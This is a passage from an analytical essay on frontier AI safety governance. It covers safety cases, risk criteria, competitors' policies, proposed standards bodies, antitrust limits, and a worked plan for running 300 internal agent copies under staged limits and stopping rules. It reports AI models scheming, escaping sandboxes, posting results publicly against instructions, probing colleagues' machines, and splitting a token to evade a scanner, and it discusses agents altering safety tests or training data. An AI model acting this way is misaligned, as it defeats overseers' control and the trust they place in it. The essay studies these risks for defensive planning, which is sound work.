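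Feakins and colleagues regard setting these requirements as one of the biggest difficulties for advanced AI, because it lacks the established standards from which other industries derive them. They say most AI safety cases start late, whereas aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests only confirm that safety. One of their examples concerns *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining rate is acceptable.

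The top claim in their example has the same gap, since it does not state how unlikely a catastrophe must be. A safety case can't set the criterion it is judged by. If the company leaves the top claim vague, a well-constructed argument may only hide the fact that nobody decided how much risk to accept.

Ziosi and colleagues raise a deeper concern, that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and may lose value and create a false sense of safety when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. This is a good reason to limit the claims made in a safety case, but not to abandon the method. The safety case for the invented model doesn't cover loss of control, and a reader can see that it doesn't. The omission would be harder to notice in a list of reassuring test results.

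### Who has to prove what?

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is mostly right, because the developer has the model, the test results and the staff, and will profit if the release goes well. Outsiders share the danger but can't run the tests. If they had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could protect itself by not testing for dangers.

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model has no route to catastrophe, so a developer that had to prove this could never release one. It is fairer for an objector to describe a specific and credible route to serious harm, and for the developer then to show that the route is closed or that the risk meets its criterion. The objector should not have to show that the harm is likely, since the developer usually holds the evidence for that.

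OpenAI adopted something similar for its training runs in September 2026. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

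A single veto puts a heavy burden on those who want to continue. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and an outside expert who knows of a danger has no formal right to an answer.

Accountants have argued over a similar question, whether a company's figures should be neutral or cautious. Investors can lose money if they buy shares after a company overstates its profit, or sell them after it understates its profit. The IASB's 2018 framework therefore calls for neutrality, supported by *prudence*, which it defines as caution when making judgements under uncertainty. Prudence does not permit deliberately understating assets or profits. Individual standards can still require stronger evidence for gains than for losses. Under IAS 37, for example, a company records a loss from a lawsuit when it is probable, but a gain only when it is virtually certain.

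Wrongly releasing a dangerous model may be far worse than wrongly delaying a safe one, so the decision should lean towards caution, but the estimates behind it should be neutral. If three teams each double their factor in a risk estimate to be safe, the final figure is eight times too high, and the executive who reads it can't tell how much of it is based on evidence. It is better for each team to give its honest estimate and range, and for the company to add one visible safety margin at the end. The EU code requires a margin of this kind, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

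### When precaution should take over

All of this assumes that the estimates are meaningful. When they aren't, a developer can use the offshore test for precaution. Under that test, if serious harm is credible but too uncertain to assess, the developer should adopt the safeguard rather than keep trying to calculate the risk.

OpenAI's August 2026 pause plausibly passed this test. The July break-out had made the route to harm credible, and OpenAI had only "preliminary evidence" about its next model's hacking ability. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before it knew whether they were necessary.

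The usual objection to precaution is that it can block anything, because someone can always imagine a way for a capable model to cause a disaster. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* warns that excessive pessimism prevents advances that would benefit society. Withholding a model also carries risks. If Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from everyone, software companies would have had less time to find flaws in their products before attackers obtained a similar tool. A rule that forbids every uncertain danger would therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

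Requiring a credible harm answers part of this objection. The developer should apply the same standard to the dangers of delay, and choose the mildest precaution that deals with the credible route to harm. That might be a smaller release or closer monitoring instead of a ban. Ziosi and colleagues mention *robust decision making*, a method from climate planning that tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. It could help find a precaution that works tolerably well in most of those futures, although it remains largely untested for frontier AI.

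The objection is harder to answer when the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction might seem infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would outweigh everything else. They suggest that the practicability test resolves this, since a company may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk. The developer then has to base the decision on how credible the route to extinction is, and competent people disagree widely about that.

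When the company adopts a precaution, it should also write down which findings would let it relax the precaution, who will look for them, and by what date. Otherwise a temporary precaution may become permanent because nobody has a reason to revisit it, or the company may drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

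## How much weight should the practice of other developers carry?

A developer with no rule and no sound analogy to follow will probably look at what its competitors do. The accounting standard IAS 8 ranks industry practice last among the sources a company can use, makes it optional, and lets any higher source override it where the two conflict. The offshore engineering guidance instead requires a company to start from good practice and do no less.

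"Practice" means different things in offshore safety and accounting. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates offshore safety, uses "good practice" to mean standards it has judged to satisfy the law, so an offshore company that follows good practice is following something close to a rule. In accounting, a practice only has to be accepted in the industry, even if no regulator has approved it.

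A shared practice is better evidence of care if following it costs companies money. A fire wall costs money, so if most platforms have one, their operators probably believe it is worth having. An accounting treatment, by contrast, may have become common because it makes profits look better.

Frontier AI is mostly closer to accounting. The EU code is the nearest thing to a recognised body of good practice, but it lets companies choose how much risk to accept. The offshore definition also covers only well-understood hazards, and many AI dangers are new. Developers usually gain by releasing a model sooner, so if they commonly skip a test, that may show only that the test is inconvenient. The offshore approach suits a few older problems better. For example, organisations have long protected valuable secrets from thieves, so a developer that guards its model's parameters less carefully than its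 competitors should have to explain why.

### What the published policies have in common

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research organisation SaferAI first published in December 2025, compares developers' policies in detail. It scores twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the matter, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if the coverage could hardly be better. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

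Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Scores on individual criteria are more useful than these overall scores to a developer that wants to know what its peers do.

| Practice | How widely the policies share it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a few named dangers, such as cyberattack | Nine of twelve cover two to four |
| Describing the outcomes the company will not tolerate | Eight score 25% or more |
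| Testing models at set intervals | Anthropic scores 100% and Naver 90%, but seven score 10% or less |
| Explaining how tests bring out a model's full abilities | OpenAI scores 90%, but five score 0% |
| Giving one senior executive responsibility for risk | Anthropic scores 75%, but the median is 0% |
| Looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed | None scores above 10% |
| Setting a number that safeguards against misuse must reach | None scores above 10% |
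| Promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings | All score 0% |

AI developers largely agree on which dangers to watch. They agree much less on how to test for them or who should be in charge, and they have almost no common practice on how well a safeguard must work.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing version of every item. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from its peers about who should make and check a decision, but much less about how much risk to accept, which is where it most needs guidance.

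These scores measure what companies have written down. xAI promised in its policy to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. A policy can also score well for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third. It scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 revision.

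The order of the companies is also sensitive to what is measured. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted more than written policies. Shared gaps are more reliable evidence than the ranking, because when all twelve companies score close to zero on something, the result does not depend much on a fine judgement about one of them.

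SaferAI describes the benchmark as aspirational, and companies in a young field would naturally score badly against industries with decades of experience. A low score therefore shows that a company has committed to less in its policy than those industries would expect, not that it is less careful than a reasonable developer would be.

Policies can also get weaker. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks in July 2025. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds, so a developer that copied it would have lacked them too. It is safer to note when a competitor adopted a safeguard and, if the competitor later dropped it, to find out whether it gave a good reason.

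Developers have gone further in agreeing on general principles. In December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development. But signing a principle takes little effort, and other developers will have something to copy only once the signatories publish what they changed to comply with it.

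### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York met a storm off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs that heard the forecast had taken shelter.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not supplying its crews with radio receivers, even though he found that only one company did so as a general policy. He reasoned that a reliable receiver was cheap and that "a whole calling" might have been too slow to adopt a useful device. In his view, the courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

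American courts still treat industry custom as relevant but not conclusive evidence of whether a company took reasonable care. Following the industry's usual precautions counts for the company, and falling short of them counts against it.

Medicine is the main exception, since courts have traditionally let the profession's customs define how carefully a doctor must act. Doctors have long training, licences and professional bodies that can strike them off, and AI safety staff have no equivalent. AI developers therefore have a weaker claim to similar treatment, even though judges understand their work no better than they understand surgery. The ratings also suggest that on many points there is no settled custom to defer to.

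The case also shows that one company's practice can matter more than the habits of all the others. The one tug company with radios had proved that radios were affordable and worked at sea. Similarly, Anthropic's detailed description of an executive responsible for risk is evidence that other developers could appoint one, even though most policies don't mention such a post. Naver's promise to test every three months, or whenever performance has grown sixfold, makes it harder for a larger company to claim that a testing schedule is impractical.

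This argument has limits, because not every safeguard is as cheap or as obviously beneficial as a radio was. Amazon uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified) to verify some of its security measures, but it also runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses. A small developer might reasonably decide that it could not do the same, but it would still need other evidence that its security worked.

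Developers should use industry practice mainly to raise their standards. If a competent competitor has a safeguard for the same danger, the developer should adopt it, do something at least as effective, or write down why neither makes sense. If no competitor has the safeguard, that alone is a poor reason to do without it. A developer should need a stronger justification for rejecting a safeguard that many companies have than for rejecting one that only a single company has tried.

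### When a competitor drops its safeguards

Some policies instead treat competitors' behaviour as a reason to do less. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own model would add little to the risk. The company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions, including that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer.

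Meta's policy could have a similar effect without mentioning safeguards. Its commitment to stop development applies to models that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Once two companies can build such a model, each could argue that its own does not uniquely enable the scenario.

The competitive argument for these clauses is serious. Suppose a company's filter blocks dangerous biology questions but also mistakenly blocks some from honest scientists. A competitor then releases an equally capable model without a filter, and both the scientists and the criminals switch to it because it answers their questions. The careful company has lost customers without preventing any harm. If it loses enough of them, it may also lose the money for safety research and its influence over what governments require.

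But clauses like these can let the least careful company set the level for everyone. Suppose company A's filter stops 95% of skilled attackers, company B's stops 90%, and a newcomer's stops 50%. If A and B both have OpenAI's condition about staying more protective, each could weaken its filter until it stopped just over 50%. If a fourth company then arrived with a filter that stopped 20%, A and B could go down to just over 20%. OpenAI also has to judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which might block some of these steps, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards makes that judgement.

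The process could also start by mistake. No policy sets a meaningful number for how well a developer's safeguards against misuse must work, so A may wrongly conclude that the newcomer's safeguards are weak. If A then relaxes its own, B sees a real reduction and responds.

A developer could keep the sound part of the argument by adding some limits to its clause:

- It applies only to safeguards against misuse, and only where attackers can really switch to the other model.
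- It never allows the risk to exceed the developer's absolute limit.
- It lapses if the competitor improves its safeguards or withdraws the model. Otherwise the developer would keep its weaker filter after the reason for it had gone.
- It works in both directions, so that the developer also reconsiders its safeguards when a competitor demonstrates a better one.

### From one company's decision to a shared rule

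A practice is more useful when other companies can examine the reasons for it. For example, OpenAI requires somebody from another team to write a dissent before a training run. If OpenAI published several of these dissents and what changed as a result, other developers could see whether the dissents had caught real problems. They could then adopt the practice, improve it, or explain why they had a better one.

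Companies would still disagree about hard cases, such as how much extra ability counts as negligible when a company relies on an older model's assessment for a new model. Accountants can send their hard cases to an interpretations committee, which publishes its reasoning. An AI equivalent could collect anonymised versions of real decisions, say which arguments it considered sound, and turn an answer into a rule once several companies had tried it. It would also need the power to withdraw an answer that worked badly.

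In 2026, the American debate focused on a more ambitious kind of body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts how quickly the idea spread. He proposed an AI version in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a body that would test models before release and, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, could slow the industry down if necessary. Within days, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this type, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

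The government's version then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first (*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

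The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing promises. The last task is close to what an interpretations committee does. The founders had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how to divide that work with the government's testing centre. Its enforcement powers were also undefined, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

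Without a government supervisor, the authority would resemble FINRA less than its founders suggest. Thomas explains that under American law, a private body's rules take effect as law only if the government approves them. The authority's standards would therefore bind only companies that agreed to them. For a developer making a safety judgement, they would still be industry practice, although written down and easier for an auditor to check.

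A state might give such standards legal force before Congress does. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed mandatory safety standards, independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. They think a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has some chance of passing, but that federal legislation is unlikely within months.

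### Who pays for the standards, and who writes them

The danger is that companies will write standards they already meet. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public members 12 board seats and the industry 10. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time.

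Thomas would keep the independent majority and require each new independent member to win support from both sides of the board. A supervising agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write one itself if the industry's answer was inadequate. The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer controlled much of the budget. The levy is better than direct fees, but it would not fully separate the funders from the developers, because Google is both a developer and a large seller of computing power.

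Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter separation. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money could support the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Public-interest institutions would carry out the tests, with access to models guaranteed in advance. Neutral funding is hard to find, and most people with the necessary expertise work for the companies. The separation matters most for the risk acceptance criterion, since developers gain directly if it is loose. Technical matters such as the format of an incident report need less protection.

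Opinions also differ on how much the government should be involved. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. Steele (2026), in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but argues from the history of finance that they cannot replace public oversight. These positions are compatible if an independent body writes the detailed standards and legislators decide who must follow them. The authority planned in September would write standards without a law specifying who must follow them, and its independence is still uncertain.

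### When safety cooperation becomes a cartel

Competitors that agree on standards may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A standard can protect the public and also keep rivals out. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the authority's first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry feared these developers would have little say in the standards. Under Thomas's design, the government supervisor would decide which companies count as frontier developers, but in a body with no supervisor, the founders presumably would.

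Companies have asked for protection from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence legislation. Officials have been hostile to the wider requests. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown.

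Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court rejected that defence. An agreement between AI companies to delay their models could face the same objection, even if their safety concerns were sincere.

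The Department of Justice could give guidance in a *business review letter*, which tells companies whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. This would suit a standards body because the companies could submit the body's actual rules. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

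Developers can get much of what they need from competitors without an agreement. If one company publishes how it tests for a danger and another independently decides to do the same, the legal risk is far lower than if they meet and promise each other not to release a model before March. Developers can start publishing their reasons without waiting for an exemption or the new authority.

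## What would the whole hierarchy look like, applied to one decision?

Suppose an AI company wants to use 300 copies of an unreleased model as researchers inside the company for 90 days. The copies would write code, run experiments and help test other models. The company's previous model did similar work for 40,000 *agent-days* (one copy working for one day) without a serious incident. The company counts an incident as serious if an agent escapes from its isolated environment, copies a model's parameters, or makes unauthorised changes to training data or safety tests.

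This case is invented, but companies do make decisions like it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it.

### An order of sources for safety decisions

The hierarchy below takes its ranking from IAS 8, its reference system from the railways, and its treatment of good practice and uncertainty from the offshore guidance. No accounting or engineering body has published it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

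1. *Check whether a standard applies.* If a law or recognised standard covers the decision and specifies what is sufficient, the company follows it. If the law only requires a plan or a report, the company does that and continues to the next step.
2. *Borrow from something similar.* The company looks for rules on similar hazards and for a reference system, and tests whether each analogy is sound.
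3. *Apply criteria stated in advance.* The company compares the remaining risk with a limit that it set before it saw the results.
4. *Use industry practice as a floor.* The company matches the safeguards of competent competitors or records why it doesn't, and never uses a competitor's weaker safeguards as an excuse to do less.
5. *Add precaution as novelty and irreversibility rise.* The less the company knows about a danger and the harder the harm would be to undo, the more it relies on cautious assumptions and strict limits.

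An AI developer should go through all five steps, even though an accountant who finds a similar standard may never need the Conceptual Framework. The rules a developer can borrow contain useful safeguards, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk.

A reasonable person could order these steps differently. An offshore engineer would probably start with industry practice, since a company has to meet that minimum regardless of the other sources. Somebody who thinks existing AI rules are weak might put the company's criteria ahead of analogy, to avoid copying a political compromise. The second objection is stronger, and in practice the criteria do come first when deciding how much risk to accept. Analogy comes first when deciding matters such as how to store parameters or who may authorise access, where a specific rule leaves less room for argument than a general aim.

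A company also has reason to consider precaution at the start, because it may be reluctant to cancel a project after spending weeks preparing it. One compromise, based on the railway criteria for significant changes, is to ask on the first day whether the project is new, hard to monitor or hard to reverse, and use the answer to decide how much work the other steps need.

### What the law and similar rules provide

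The laws on internal use mostly require plans and reports. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When it decides to use a model extensively inside the company, it must review whether its safeguards are adequate. It must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so a 90-day project will probably overlap with at least one report. New York's law is almost identical. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan.

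The EU's position is less clear because the AI Act does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use. Companies that sign the EU code must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves or commit sabotage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on models that do this kind of work.

The company therefore has duties but no specified level of safety to meet. It also can't count on outsiders to notice a mistake. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that public scrutiny often leads companies to fix problems with a released model, but internal use attracts no such scrutiny.

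The closest rules for a similar hazard are those on employees who misuse their access. Delaney and colleagues already organise their advice on AI agents around means, motive and opportunity, as an investigator might for a person. Comparing agents with employees can also reveal dangers that AI specialists miss. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) compares a draft safety case for a coding agent with British guidance on insider risk, and finds that the draft had not considered whether the agent might influence employees or get access to data on behalf of a malicious person.

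The company can borrow access limits and the rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. It should not borrow the practice of giving long-serving staff more freedom, because the track record belongs to an earlier model.

### Why 40,000 clean agent-days are not enough

The previous model is the obvious reference system. Even if the company assumes that the new model is no more dangerous, the previous model's clean record is less reassuring than it seems.

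If serious incidents occur at a constant rate *r* per agent-day, the chance of having none in *n* agent-days is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* clean agent-days, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, but can't rule out a rate just under that. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same rule for industrial software. For the invented company:

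- The upper bound on the rate is 3 ÷ 40,000, or 0.000075 serious incidents per agent-day.
- The project would use 300 × 90, or 27,000 agent-days.
- At the upper bound, the company should expect 27,000 × 0.000075, or about two serious incidents.

Two is the highest figure that fits the record at this level of confidence, and the true rate could be much lower. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives another way to interpret the same evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate, the chance that a clean period *t₀* will be followed by a further clean period *t* is *t₀*/(*t* + *t₀*). Here that is 40,000 ÷ 67,000, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one serious incident.

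Suppose the company's criterion is an expected 0.01 serious incidents over the whole project. To show this from a clean record alone, it would need about 8.1 million agent-days (3 × 27,000 ÷ 0.01). With 300 copies running constantly, that would take 74 years. Littlewood and Strigini's formula is less demanding, but showing a 99% chance of a clean project would still require about 2.7 million agent-days.

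These calculations also depend on conditions that the company probably can't meet. Ladkin stresses that future use must match past use exactly, and gives the example of a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

A new model is a much larger change than a new environment. OpenAI found in 2026 that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but its new long-running model often kept trying. During one internal test, the new model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted its results on the public website GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only on the company's Slack. OpenAI would have learned little about this behaviour from the earlier models, however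 many clean days they had.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little a company learns from its past successes. If all five of a company's previous models had been safe in internal use, an observer with no other information should give the sixth a 6 in 7 chance (about 86%) of being safe. Even this assumes that the six projects are comparable, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are.

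The company must also have detected every failure, because an agent that quietly altered a safety test might leave the record looking clean. The record also depends on what the company counts as "serious". Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model explored other machines in its user's area and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. Another company might call that serious, and its record would look worse.

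The copies are also unlikely to fail independently, since they share the same parameters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how confident an assessor can be when tests may influence or resemble one another. In one of its examples, further passes eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, presumably because such a long run of them suggests that the tests are too alike.

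Suppose the 40,000 agent-days came from 200 copies that ran for 200 days, and that if any copy failed, all would fail on the same day. The company would then have only 200 independent observations. The upper bound would be 3 ÷ 200, or 0.015 failures a day, or about 1.4 failures in 90 days. That is slightly fewer than two, but each could involve all 300 copies at once.

Other kinds of evidence can supplement the record. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each query in a test set is to produce a dangerous response, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. Going from 40,000 to 8.1 million is an increase of about 200 times, which is within that range. But the method forecasts responses to queries, and a query is much simpler than a day of independent research.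 The company could therefore use the result to find weaknesses but not to prove that it meets its criterion.

### A requirement that the company can test

The company can work out how good its safeguards must be if the model does misbehave, instead of trying to show that it almost never will. The clean record is consistent with about two serious incidents under the old safeguards. To reduce that number to 0.01, additional safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 200 of the incidents that the old ones would let through.

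The company can test that. If 600 independent attempts to defeat the new safeguards all fail, the same rule of three gives 95% confidence that the safeguards fail less than once in 200 attempts. Specialists could write some of the attempts, and the company could instruct the model to make others. Each attempt should be one that would have defeated the old safeguards, since stopping easy attempts would prove little.

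This evidence has weaknesses too. The real model might find a method that nobody tried, and 600 variations on one trick aren't 600 independent tests. The argument still assumes that the new model would cause no more trouble than the old one. Because the argument combines two 95% bounds, the company can be only about 90% confident that both hold. But the company can run 600 tests within weeks, and a critic can examine each one.

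The company should test the safeguards together, because their failures may not be independent. If they were, a monitor that misses one attempt in 10 and a sandbox that fails one time in 20 would meet the requirement. But a model that is good at escaping may also be good at hiding the attempt. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, once split an access token into two pieces to get it past a scanner.

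### Limits, stages and stopping rules

Precaution matters most where harm would be irreversible. The company couldn't recall stolen parameters the way it could delete bad code from a sandbox. Delaney and colleagues add that a model could corrupt the training data or automated graders for the next generation of models, and that this damage could compound and be hard to detect. So however well the first weeks go, the company gives the copies no access to model parameters, no live internet connection, and no power to change training data, safety tests or their own monitoring.

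Industry practice provides a minimum for the rest. OpenAI now has a monitor that follows a long task from start to finish and can pause it, and a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's training jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The invented company should match these measures or record why it needs something different.

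It also shouldn't start with 300 copies. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar problem with new aircraft. Airlines had flown the Airbus A320 series more than 62 million times, but flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand flights, so no test programme could justify confidence in the whole life of an aircraft type. The paper argues that regulators initially need enough confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft that will be flying then. Experience from that period then supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

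| Stage | Copies | Days | Agent-days | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 200 | Repeat finished projects in a closed environment |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | Work on current research code, with a person approving every change |
| 3 | 300 | 60 | 18,000 | Run experiments within the fixed limits, with a person approving changes to shared systems |

This plan provides 20,200 agent-days, about a quarter fewer than the company wanted. The stages help because an early failure would involve 20 copies doing old work instead of 300 doing new work, and the company could learn from it before continuing. They do not make an incident much less likely. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the original 27,000 agent-days would have a 40% chance of at least one serious incident, regardless of how many stages they were split into.

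Ten clean days should not be enough to start the next stage either. Two hundred clean agent-days show only that the rate of serious incidents is below 0.015 per agent-day, which would still allow four or five a day with 300 copies. Before each stage, the company should also repeat the tests of its safeguards and confirm that the emergency stop works.

The stopping rules need to be just as specific:

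- If any agent reaches an outside network or gains access to parameters, the company stops every copy, because all of them may share the fault.
- If the monitoring or the emergency stop fails, the company also stops every copy, even if no agent has done anything wrong.
- If the safeguards block a serious attempt, the project returns to the previous stage until the company understands the cause.
- The project restarts only when the company has fixed the cause, the fix has worked in a replay of the incident, and somebody outside the project has agreed.

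The emergency stop deserves this much attention because an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI in September 2026 and a run continued for two and a half hours. With 300 copies, the same failure would allow 750 hours of work by agents that should have stopped, compared with about three hours if the control worked in 35 seconds.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused a class of work that included research runs in which frontier models could execute code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research tasks stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Such a restart condition is useful if the company writes the standard down before anyone asks to resume. Replaying an incident has limits as a test, since OpenAI found that a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour when it returns to the same situation.

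### The decision record

Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards require organisations to record and communicate the results of a risk assessment, and to review them at an appropriate level. A *decision record* adds the reasons for the choice and the options the company rejected. For the 300 copies, the record might contain these entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May up to 300 copies of the new model do internal research for 90 days? |
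| Rules that apply | State laws and the EU code require plans, reviews and reports, but set no level of risk |
| Sources borrowed | Insider-threat rules for access, and containment rules for the sandbox |
| Sources rejected | The previous model's clean record as proof of safety, because the new model is more persistent; a competitor's six months of internal use, because its safeguards are unknown |
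| Criterion | At most 0.01 expected serious incidents, with the reason for choosing that figure |
| Deviations | The company's framework prescribes an escape test that both models pass easily, so the team used 600 harder attempts |
| Assumptions | The new model causes no more trouble than the old one; the safeguards fail less than once in 200 times; monitoring detects every serious incident |
| Dissent | A researcher on another team objects that 300 copies could fail together; the company responds by keeping them in six separate groups of 50 |
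| Decision | Approve stage 1 only, with a new decision before each later stage |
| Owner | A named executive who does not manage the project |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as the model, its tools or its access change |

The entry on assumptions might have helped with the Boeing 787, whose makers never explicitly justified their belief that a battery failure would stay in one cell. In this case, the entry shows that the weakest assumption is that the new model will cause no more trouble than the old one. The company has little reason to believe this because it knows the new model is more persistent, so the executive approves only the first stage.

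The record should give the reason for the criterion, which is easy to leave out. The draft safety case that Barrett and colleagues wrote for a coding agent set a target of 1 in 10,000 for its top claim, and their own review found that nobody had derived the figure. The record should also state the definition of harm it uses. OpenAI, for example, has two overlapping frameworks and explains that they may define catastrophic risk differently.

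Copying another company's safety case would save little of this work. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse one in which Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming inside Google. The argument relied on Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also concerned harm of more than about $1 billion, while the fictional customer wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

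One objection is that a company making dozens of such decisions a week would spend more time documenting projects than checking them. Only projects that are new, hard to monitor or hard to reverse should therefore need a full record. For the rest, a few lines explaining why the project is routine should be enough, as long as someone regularly reviews the combined effect of these projects.

### Does the person who signs understand the case?

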